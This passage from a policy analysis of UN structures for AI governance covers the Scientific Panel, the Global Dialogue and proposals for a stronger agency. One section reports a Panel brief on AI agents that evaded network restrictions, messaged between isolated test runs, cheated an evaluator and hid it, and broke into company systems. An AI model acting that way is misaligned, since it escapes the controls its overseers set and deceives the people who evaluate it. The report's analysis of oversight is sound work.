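UN80 would merge UN Women again, this time with UNFPA, which works on reproductive health, population data and violence against women. UNFPA is larger, with expenses of about $1.53 billion in 2024. Guterres defended the idea to the General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that bodies performing "essentially the same function" should ask whether they need separate systems.

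The UN's own assessment gives that argument only limited support. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* that the assessment team found the two agencies had distinct and complementary mandates and that their projects did not overlap much. The team still called the merger "technically sound", provided that the new agency kept both mandates and governments dealt with the political, legal and funding risks.

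The team estimated that the merger, once complete, would save $32 million to $38 million a year, or roughly 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of the about $2.2 billion the two agencies spent in 2024. The team said that the new agency would need to keep this money, so donors would save nothing. The case for merging therefore has to rest on the new agency doing a better job, which is much harder to estimate.

The two agencies' boards commissioned a separate report on alternatives, which found that closer cooperation could save significant sums without a merger, and that merging would bring transition costs and disrupt operations. More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals signed a letter asking Guterres to withdraw the plan. They argued that it would create "one larger, more exposed target" in place of two agencies, at a time when some governments are hostile to both. They also said no one had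 shown that a merger would speed up progress for women. These groups have worked with the two agencies for years and have reason to fear change, but the assessment team's findings on overlap support part of their case.

Supporters can reply that two agencies with shrinking budgets may be easier targets than one with more staff and money, and that a larger agency would carry more weight with UNDP or a finance ministry. This is possible, since UN Women has struggled to be heard partly because it is small.

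The proposal also has a drawback that is easy to miss in the argument over savings. UN Women is supposed to hold the rest of the UN to account, and the merged agency would have several times as many projects of its own to protect. If it gave UNICEF's work on girls a poor rating, UNICEF might reasonably wonder whether the rating reflected the evidence or a dispute over a grant. Resident coordinators faced similar suspicion when they also ran UNDP's offices.

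By September 2026 states had not decided. Guterres said he would consider next steps in light of the boards' conclusions, but his opponents feared he would press ahead anyway.

### Two training bodies that states did agree to merge

The General Assembly has approved a much smaller merger. From January 2027, the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), which trains diplomats and officials, will merge with the UN System Staff College, which trains the UN's own employees.

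The new body will have 153 staff, 26 per cent fewer than the two have now, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026). That implies about 54 lost jobs. UNITAR's head expects savings of $5.5 million to $7 million, against one-off costs of $7 million to $9 million. The savings equal $100,000 to $130,000 per lost job, about what a UN professional costs in a year, so they are probably annual and come almost entirely from employing fewer people. If so, the merger would pay for itself in one to one and a half years, provided the costs stay within the estimate. The cost estimate may leave out lost productivity, which is a large part of the cost of new British departments.

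This case fits Guterres's principle far better than UN Women and UNFPA do. Both bodies run courses, and neither has a mandate that the other might weaken, so nobody has to decide whether a human rights objection should stop a development project. Two AI training programmes in different UN agencies could probably merge on similar terms, but that would not help the staff who object to a face-matching system change UNDP's decision.

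## What the United Nations has built for AI so far

Since 2020 the UN has set up a working group of agencies, a scientific panel, a yearly conference and an office in the Secretariat to deal with AI. All four produce information or discussion, and it is hard to find a project that any agency changed as a result. States have not created a joint programme for AI like UNAIDS or a merged agency like UN Women.

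### The agencies' working group

In October 2020 the High-level Committee on Programmes, a group of senior officials that works under the Chief Executives Board, created a temporary working group on AI led by ITU and UNESCO. The committee approved the group's terms of reference in March 2021, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. Its four tasks were to help agencies exchange information, build up the UN's own skills, add to existing efforts, and help agencies cooperate when they train governments. The tasks did not include reviewing an agency's project or settling a dispute between agencies.

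In 2022 the group wrote ten principles for the ethical use of AI inside the UN, and the Board endorsed them that September. This went further than collation, because the agencies accepted a common standard for the tools they run themselves. The standard could even lead to integration if an agency gave up a tool it wanted because of a human rights principle, but no such case appears in the Board's account of the group's work. In the face-matching case the users would be a welfare ministry and the police, so UNDP could argue that the principles do not cover the purchase.

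In March 2024, the committee approved the *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance*, the best-known product of the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The paper mostly catalogues the UN's existing types of institution and the international rules that already apply to AI. It also gave agencies a shared position to put to the advisory body on AI that Guterres had appointed.

In October 2024 the committee extended the group for 12 months and asked for a few practical outputs. The main one was the searchable hub of AI initiatives, which only collates information. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the UN counted 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024. Some of that 80 per cent rise may come from more careful reporting, but agencies were probably starting projects much faster than any committee could have examined them. Participants at an ITU meeting wanted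 the UN to add a system-wide reporting framework by 2026. Like UN Women's scorecard, it might improve agencies' general habits without changing any particular project.

The UN also duplicated part of the group's job. After a joint session in October 2023, the Board's management committee set up a separate task force on the UN's use of AI, which the ten principles cover. A 2024 United Nations report warned that agencies risked duplicating work if they ran their AI projects separately.

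In October 2025 the programme committee thanked the working group and ended its mandate, explaining that the committee's subgroups are temporary and deal with internal matters. The group continued to operate. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes it as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with more than 50 members and a secretariat provided jointly by ITU and UNESCO. It is unclear which committee, if any, can now ask it for results.

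ITU and UNESCO also run their own AI programmes and compete with other agencies for money, which puts them in much the same position as UNOCT. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others. He names no agency, but he was lobbied himself, so he is well placed to know.

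### What states agreed in resolution 79/325

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. It took almost a year to agree on the details, and adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The first clause creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and publish an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs on particular themes. The Panel may therefore report that face-matching software tends to make more mistakes on groups that are rare in its training data, but it may not advise the UN against paying for such software. Its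 mandate covers only existing research, so it does not provide for testing the software.

Barring the panel from making recommendations makes outside interference less likely. But somebody else has to turn its findings into decisions, and the Assembly did not assign that job to anyone.

The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them.

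The fourth and fifth clauses create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. Its seven topics include safe AI systems, help for countries with too little computing power, and human rights. The two co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

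One earlier draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, and a later one for a negotiated declaration, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The final text only has the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

The ninth clause matters most for the integration test because it is the only one that connects the Panel's findings to agencies' work. In it, the Assembly "encourages" agencies, within their own mandates and resources, to consider the Panel's and the Dialogue's contributions when they help countries build AI skills. UNDP would still comply if it read the annual report and then funded the whole face-matching package.

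The Secretary-General has to find staff for both bodies "within existing resources" while the UN's regular budget is shrinking. Donors may also contribute voluntarily if the contributions are public. The Assembly has therefore required from the start the donor transparency that campaign groups spent years requesting from UNOCT. In practice, the arrangement relies on agencies lending staff, and an agency that is cutting jobs may want them back.

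### Civilian AI in one resolution, military AI in another

The resolution's opening paragraphs restrict the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". Eight months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), resolution 79/239, which covers military AI from design to decommissioning and excludes civilian AI.

| | Resolution 79/325 | Resolution 79/239 |
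|---|---|---|
| Adopted | August 2025 | December 2024 |
| Covers | Civilian AI | Military AI |
| Creates | The Panel and the yearly Dialogue | Voluntary exchanges of views, and one report collecting governments' opinions |
| Money | Existing resources and public voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions |
| Human rights | One of the Dialogue's seven topics | An affirmation that human rights law applies |
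| Poorer countries | Help with skills, software and computing power | Voluntary sharing of knowledge and good practice |

States divided the subject by who uses the AI rather than by portfolio, since each text touches on security, development and human rights. Governments guard military information closely, so excluding military AI probably helped make consensus possible in 2025.

This division is a problem because the same software can have both civilian and military uses. If the army in the face-matching case wanted to run the same searches as the police at the road checkpoints that armed men still attack, the register, the software and the error rates would be the same, but the Panel could write only about the police. Diplomats meeting under resolution 79/239 could discuss the army's searches in general terms, but not the welfare system that put the register within the army's reach.

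The warning from the peace mission's mediators fits neither process well. The police are civilians, so a discussion of their software belongs in the Dialogue. But the mediators worry that former rebels will keep their weapons, and no topic on the Dialogue's list covers peace agreements.

A third process, under a separate treaty on conventional weapons, covers only autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start writing rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Government experts have two years to produce a text, and nobody knows yet whether it will be binding. Of the three processes, this one has come closest to producing rules.

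Guterres has not always kept civilian and military AI separate. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that he used his opening speech at the first Dialogue, where military AI is off the agenda, to repeat his call for controls on "killer robots".

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence before they act but may find it is too late once the evidence is clear.

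The report covers seven fields, including the economy, security and human rights. One group of experts therefore addressed all three portfolios in a single document, which few UN bodies do. On development, the report found that poorer countries lack both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent and all other countries share about 10 per cent. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

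Five days later the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The format left little room for negotiation. If each state had spoken for three minutes, the statements would have filled about eight and a half of the roughly 12 hours in two UN working days. In January, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University had warned in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) against two days of scripted national statements.

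Governments mostly wanted to talk about development. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and resources first, while most of the others put safety first. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights in their statements, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. Speakers also said little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Several speakers had only a few minutes, so leaving out human rights is weak evidence of hostility to them. But governments control what a UN body does, and most of them started from one portfolio, development.

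The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw convergence in four areas, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI can help development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
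3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs recorded four areas where governments agreed, and none is about safety or security, even though safety had its own session in Geneva and the Panel had just reported that safeguards were falling behind. The first area mentions risks only as something to weigh against opportunities. Governments had therefore not yet agreed on the Panel's central warning.

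The co-chairs said that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation had hoped, among other things, for an options paper on how AI institutions could fit together. It expected the work to take two Dialogues, so it is too early to call the paper's absence a failure.

### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers a specific series of incidents. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work got around the restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of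 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Panel explained that three conditions had come together: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. Failures of this kind can spread across borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel therefore raised the possibility that companies' own management of these risks is no longer enough, and that states may need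 to treat them as a question of "collective security".

In UN language, collective security is the Security Council's responsibility. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, which took place two days after the brief appeared. France called the meeting and must have planned it well before then, so the brief did not cause it. Bengio attended, and the United States and China took opposite positions on international governance.

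The Council's members still had a detailed public account of the incident, whereas the Secretariat did not give their predecessors one on Sri Lanka in 2009. UN officials cannot review or approve the Panel's findings, so they could not tone the brief down or hold it back. The comparison is limited because the Panel was criticising a company's tests, while the officials in 2009 were afraid of a government. The Panel will find it harder to stay independent when a finding embarrasses a powerful member state.

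The brief's influence ends there, however. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and recommended none of them. Resolution 79/325 has the co-chairs report to the General Assembly and the Dialogue, but gives the Panel no route to the Security Council, the Human Rights Council or any agency's governing board. The Panel has no right to inspect anything. For the brief it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and on published research.

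Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated OpenAI's negligence as a technical puzzle. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They want the company held liable under existing law, a remedy they accuse the Panel of sidelining. They also criticize the Panel for using words such as "willingly" to describe software, despite a note warning readers not to take such language literally.

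Their account of the agents is hard to accept in full, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to deceive the company's own evaluator. The Panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the brief discusses liability, though mainly its difficulties. Both explanations can be true, since a company may carelessly test agents that have also learned to hide what they do.

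The argument matters for an AI body because how the incident is explained affects who handles it. It goes to security officials if it is mainly about loss of control, but to courts and regulators if it is mainly about corporate negligence, in which case the people whose data the agents reached become claimants. In 2026, no UN office has the job of considering both explanations and deciding who should act.

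### Who is on the Panel, and who supports it

Critics have also questioned the Panel's independence from the industry. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The limit of two members per employer does not prevent this, because it applies to each company separately.

In September the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, added that the UN had admitted conflicts of interest. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong, and a conflict that a member has disclosed breaks no rule. But the rule is weak, because the Assembly required donations to the Panel to be public without requiring the same of members' declarations of interest. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on journalists to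 learn of conflicts.

Oweke points to a more general gap, which is that Resolution 79/325 contains very little about how the AI Panel should work. That lets the Panel respond to an incident within weeks, but its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of governments that decides their rules on conflicts of interest and on how they approve reports, but this means a climate assessment takes six or seven years.

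The Panel's support staff come from ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates them. The Office is part of the Secretariat and is headed by Amandeep Gill. The same three organisations form the joint secretariat of the Dialogue, and their heads appeared together at the opening session recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the Office the secretariat and preferred to draw on the agencies in the working group. The resolution does not name the Office.

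The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies can decide little. It organises conferences, including the one described in its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026), and runs an online portal for the Global Digital Compact. It may not direct the Panel's scientific work, and the resolution gives it no say over another UN body's projects or budget. In the face-matching case, Gill could invite UNDP, the human rights office and the peace mission to a meeting, but each of them could then carry on as before.

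Like the slimmed-down UNAIDS secretariat, the Office has little reason to compete with the agencies it brings together. That would change if it started raising money for AI projects in developing countries.

### What happens in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs have to hold the consultations on common understandings. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the meeting, and the Panel also plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing AI rules work. The brief on existing rules is the closest the Panel has come to the question of what governments should do.

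The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel is more secure than the Dialogue because its members have three-year terms that run into 2029. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year but names a place only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues report took this to mean that only one more meeting is certain.

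The review is also the first scheduled chance to change what either body can do. The Assembly could drop the military exclusion, provide regular funding, or require agencies to respond to the Panel's findings. Some governments want to create a stronger body. The Assembly can act by resolution, without a treaty, but the softening of the 2025 drafts suggests how much governments will give up to reach consensus.

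By then a new UN secretary-general will have been in office for about eight months. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, regard the choice of secretary-general as critical for AI governance, which Guterres made one of his main causes. A successor less interested in AI could leave the Panel's secretariat short of staff without anyone's approval, but could not abolish the Panel, because the Assembly created it.

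## Proposals for a stronger international AI body

Experts and officials have proposed several stronger arrangements that governments could consider at the review in September 2027. Whether a new body could change a purchase like the face-matching system depends largely on who governs it, who pays for it, what it may decide, which portfolios it covers, and how it settles disputes.

### An office now, an agency perhaps later

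The mildest proposal comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommends a small AI office in the Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General, borrow staff from other UN bodies and use the Secretariat's existing funding arrangements. The office would support a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, talk to companies and campaign groups, and advise the Secretary-General on AI in security, development and human rights. ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD would help lead a steering committee to review progress every three months.

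The experts described the office's work as "soft coordination" and gave it no say over other agencies' projects. They also proposed no procedure for settling disputes between agencies. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now does much of the work they proposed.

The experts' idea for a global AI fund could affect more decisions. Governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute money or computing power, and a board drawn from those groups, campaign groups and UN agencies would oversee the fund. It would pay for shared computing time, data sets and safety testing tools for countries that can't afford them. The board would control the money, so it could refuse to pay for a system until the buyer had dealt with a human rights objection. The experts' outline does not require this, but the board could adopt that rule without a new treaty.

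They also considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and decided against recommending one for the time being. In their consultations the case for such an agency "has not been made thus far", and governments showed little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The experts preferred something the UN could set up within a year and adjust as the technology changed. But they warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, and they suggested some signs that it was time to act:

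- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- AI systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- indications of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people

The first sign looks much closer than it did in 2024. The UN's scientific panel has since described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. People could still stop these agents, but the experts' threshold was the prospect of uncontrollable systems, not an actual loss of control. The case for a stronger agency has therefore much improved, though some governments, above all the United States, still don't want one.

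### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a stronger AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its members share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, and in return most let inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 182 states have signed comprehensive inspection agreements.

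A board of 35 governments runs the International Atomic Energy Agency between annual meetings of all its members. Membership dues pay for most of the inspections, while voluntary contributions pay for much of the technical aid. If inspectors report a breach, the board can refer the state to the Security Council and cut the agency's aid to it. In 2007 the board halted or reduced more than 20 aid projects in Iran after the Security Council had imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. This meets the test for integration because a security finding changed development projects, although the Council had already made most of the decisions.

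Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, a state can take a disagreement about the agreement's meaning to arbitration, but it cannot use arbitration to contest a finding by the board that inspectors are unable to rule out the diversion of nuclear material. An AI body could adopt a similar rule, so that governments could dispute what they had promised but could not suspend a test result by starting a legal case.

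However, the IAEA has no human rights portfolio, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials that governments mostly control, and they are expensive to build and hard to hide. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI expects weaponising AI to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Companies own many of the most capable AI systems, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it elsewhere. The software in the face-matching case would run on ordinary servers, so an inspector looking for dangerous material would find nothing unusual.

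Supporters can reply that training the most capable models still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are housed in large buildings. Two countries have most of this computing power, so there would be relatively few places to inspect. This is a good reply to concerns about loss of control, which centre on a handful of very capable models, but it doesn't address a police force's misuse of cheap software.

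Deciding whom to inspect is harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI body that copied this arrangement would inspect Brazil and Kenya and leave the United States and China largely alone. Developing countries would have little reason to accept that, and the body would miss the companies that build the most capable models.

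The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded partly to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful use, but this did not work out as planned, which is a warning for plans to pool computing power. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought CERN, the European physics laboratory where governments share equipment and staff, was a closer model, but AI would need facilities in many more countries.

It also pointed to bodies that enforce rules without nuclear-style inspections. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and governments can restrict airlines from countries that don't meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, has no founding treaty and relies on members reviewing one another, which damages the reputation of states with weak controls. In the face-matching case, restricting access to buyers would suit better than inspecting laboratories,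 because the supplier wants a sale. This would work only if other sellers had to meet the same standard, since otherwise the government could buy from one of them.

### Two plans from China

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work under a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the writing group worked in China, and the report criticises export controls and technology blockades, two of the Chinese government's main complaints about American policy.

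One proposal is for a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and other UN bodies. At first it would align the agendas of bodies such as UNESCO, ITU and the Human Rights Council. Later it could set standards and oversee how governments apply them, and governments could take on binding duties through conventions. Because the platform would build on existing offices, their budgets would cover most of the initial costs.

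The scientific panel would sort risks by severity. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialist organisations would handle risks in particular fields, and senior national leaders would take up the most serious ones. This would save time, but it might send the face-matching case to the wrong place. A faulty welfare system looks like a routine technical matter, but the danger to the peace agreement becomes clear only when someone combines the error rates with the mediators' warning about the former rebels.

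The programme also calls for binding procedures to settle cross-border disputes among governments, companies, researchers and the public. These would be stronger than anything the UN has for AI, and people harmed by the face-matching system might eventually be able to bring a case against a foreign supplier. But the list of parties does not include UN agencies, so the human rights office could not use the procedures to challenge UNDP's grant. The two bodies would still have to rely on their ordinary coordination.

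China has also created a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and China launched it a year later. China initially said the organisation would aim to help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and align national rules and technical standards. These aims put development first and included no power to stop a member's project or rule on a dispute between members.

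The organisation is intergovernmental, so it answers to its member governments, and the UN has no authority over it. If most of its money came from China, other members would have the same reason for concern as UNOCT's critics, who worry about that office's dependence on Qatar and Saudi Arabia. It could still attract many countries quickly if it can offer computing power and training, which most governments asked for at the first Global Dialogue.

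### Testing models and keeping to a deadline

Gabriel Accascina, a former UNDP official, makes a more modest proposal in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a July 2026 opinion essay in PassBlue. He argues that the UN deals with AI only after companies have released it and has no presence where they build and test it. British and American government institutes already test new models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies, and Accascina wants the UN to offer the other 191 member states the same assurance.

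Accascina would start with a small permanent testing unit under a UN80 mandate. The UN already has some of what the unit would need, including the International Computing Centre, which provides computing services to UN agencies. Companies would extend their existing agreements to the unit, and he thinks they would benefit because one international test could spare them many separate national ones.

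His strongest evidence is from mid-2026, when the US Department of Commerce used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the department allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. One government had decided which countries' institutions could have a tool that affects people everywhere. However, a UN testing unit would not have reversed that decision, because it would report on a model's safety and have no control over exports.

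The essay does not propose a governing board, a budget or a way to settle disputes. All three would matter as soon as the unit published a bad result, because a company that had volunteered for testing could withdraw. Accascina answers doubts about American and Chinese cooperation by noting that nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. That history is less encouraging than he suggests, because comprehensive inspections came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The unit could start much sooner than a treaty-based agency, but it would have little power at first.

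Guterres has asked governments for something more ambitious but has not specified its form. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged them to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

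The call leaves member states to decide on governance, funding, powers and disputes. It concentrates on safety, which belongs to the security portfolio, while the summit's declaration asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI for poorer countries. A year of work would end about two months after the UN's digital review, so governments could use the review to negotiate the framework. But Guterres will have left office almost 11 months before his deadline.

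### Where governments stand

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Governments nevertheless disagree about whether the UN should have more authority over AI.

Most recently, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release of 25 November, reports 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, while Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The vote probably took place on 24 November, because Russian media reported the result while it was still that day in New York. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

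Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing AI for development and leaves out military uses. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reports that Russia argues AI should not be the privilege of a few states and companies, and that developing countries need more access to it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of trying to delay important decisions.

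The United States objected that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the text lacked consensus. Many of the 57 votes against were about this draft and how Russia had brought it forward, so they don't show that 57 governments oppose a stronger UN role.

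Under the draft, governments and others must also respect, protect and promote human rights throughout an AI system's life. Governments that campaign for human rights at the UN voted against the draft, while North Korea sponsored it. Its human rights provision, like those in the counter-terrorism strategy, gives nobody the power to stop a project.

The Russian draft's majority would be too small for any body that needed money from UN dues. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting yes or no on budgetary questions. The draft won 79 of 136 yes or no votes, or 58 per cent. It would have reached two thirds if 12 opponents had switched sides or 35 abstainers had voted yes. A less divisive sponsor might find those votes, since the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to AP (2026).

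The United States cast one of the two votes against the panel and had asked for the recorded vote, according to the UN account of the meeting. In 2025 it also opposed a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. American diplomats warned that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association links this position to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. Russia and North Korea also voted against that resolution, so both support UN discussion of AI only if it excludes their armed forces.

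At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But the United States has made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. The agreement lets Washington share warnings with its main rival without accepting a UN body's authority over American companies.

Developing countries' requests are more practical. Cuba wants them to have a real part in creating AI and setting the rules for it. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. The participants also wanted stronger institutions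 to manage AI risks and an international effort to keep the most capable models under human control, so rich countries are not the only ones concerned about safety.

### Which proposals could change a decision

The proposals for an AI body that would work through the UN, or be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, differ mainly in how many of the details their supporters have decided.

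| Proposal | Who governs | Who pays | What it may decide | Portfolios | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI office | Secretary-General | Secretariat, with borrowed staff | Its own support work and advice | All three | No procedure |
| Agency like the IAEA | Board of member states | Dues and voluntary money | Whether a state has broken its promises, and whether the agency's aid continues | Security and development | Arbitration, except over inspection findings |
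| UN-centred platform | General Assembly gives the mandate | Existing UN offices at first | Agendas, then standards and oversight | All three, mainly security and development | Binding procedures, with no mention of UN agencies |
| Testing unit | Not settled | Not settled | Its test findings | Mainly security | Not settled |
| Guterres's framework | Member states to decide | Member states to decide | Member states to decide | Mainly security | Member states to decide |

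The AI office would only collate information and coordinate. China's organisation, judged by the aims announced in 2025, would also coordinate, mostly on development. Of the three, only the testing unit would produce new evidence, but a development agency could read its findings and still carry on with a project.

An agency like the IAEA could integrate its work because the same board would receive the inspectors' findings and control the aid, but it would control only aid from its own budget. If such an agency had offered free computing power to the government in the face-matching case, it could have withdrawn the offer when the police began to misuse the register, but it would have had no control over UNDP's $30 million. States would also have to add human rights to the agency's founding treaty, since the nuclear model provides no way for a finding of discrimination to affect aid.

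The UN-centred platform would only coordinate UNESCO, ITU and the other agencies, because they would keep their own boards and budgets. It could do more if governments gave it oversight of the agencies as well as of states and companies. The global fund could join security, development and human rights with the least legal change, by making a human rights and security review a condition of payment. A donor could still avoid the condition by giving money directly to UNDP.

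## What the cases have in common, and the design they support

Nearly all of the UN's earlier attempts at joint action had the same weakness as a shared fund that donors can bypass. Someone had authority over a small budget or office, while the agencies kept control of the money and careers that mattered most to them. The table's last column gives the usual result of each case and omits rare successes.

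| Case | Control of money | Authority over staff | Boards | Who settles disputes | Main funding | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering as One pilots | Joint committee, pooled fund only | Coordinator's own office | Many | Coordinator, pooled fund only | Voluntary | Coordination |
| Resident coordinators since 2019 | None over agencies | Coordinator's own office | Many | Nobody | Mixed, about a fifth from dues | Coordination in meetings, collation in workplans |
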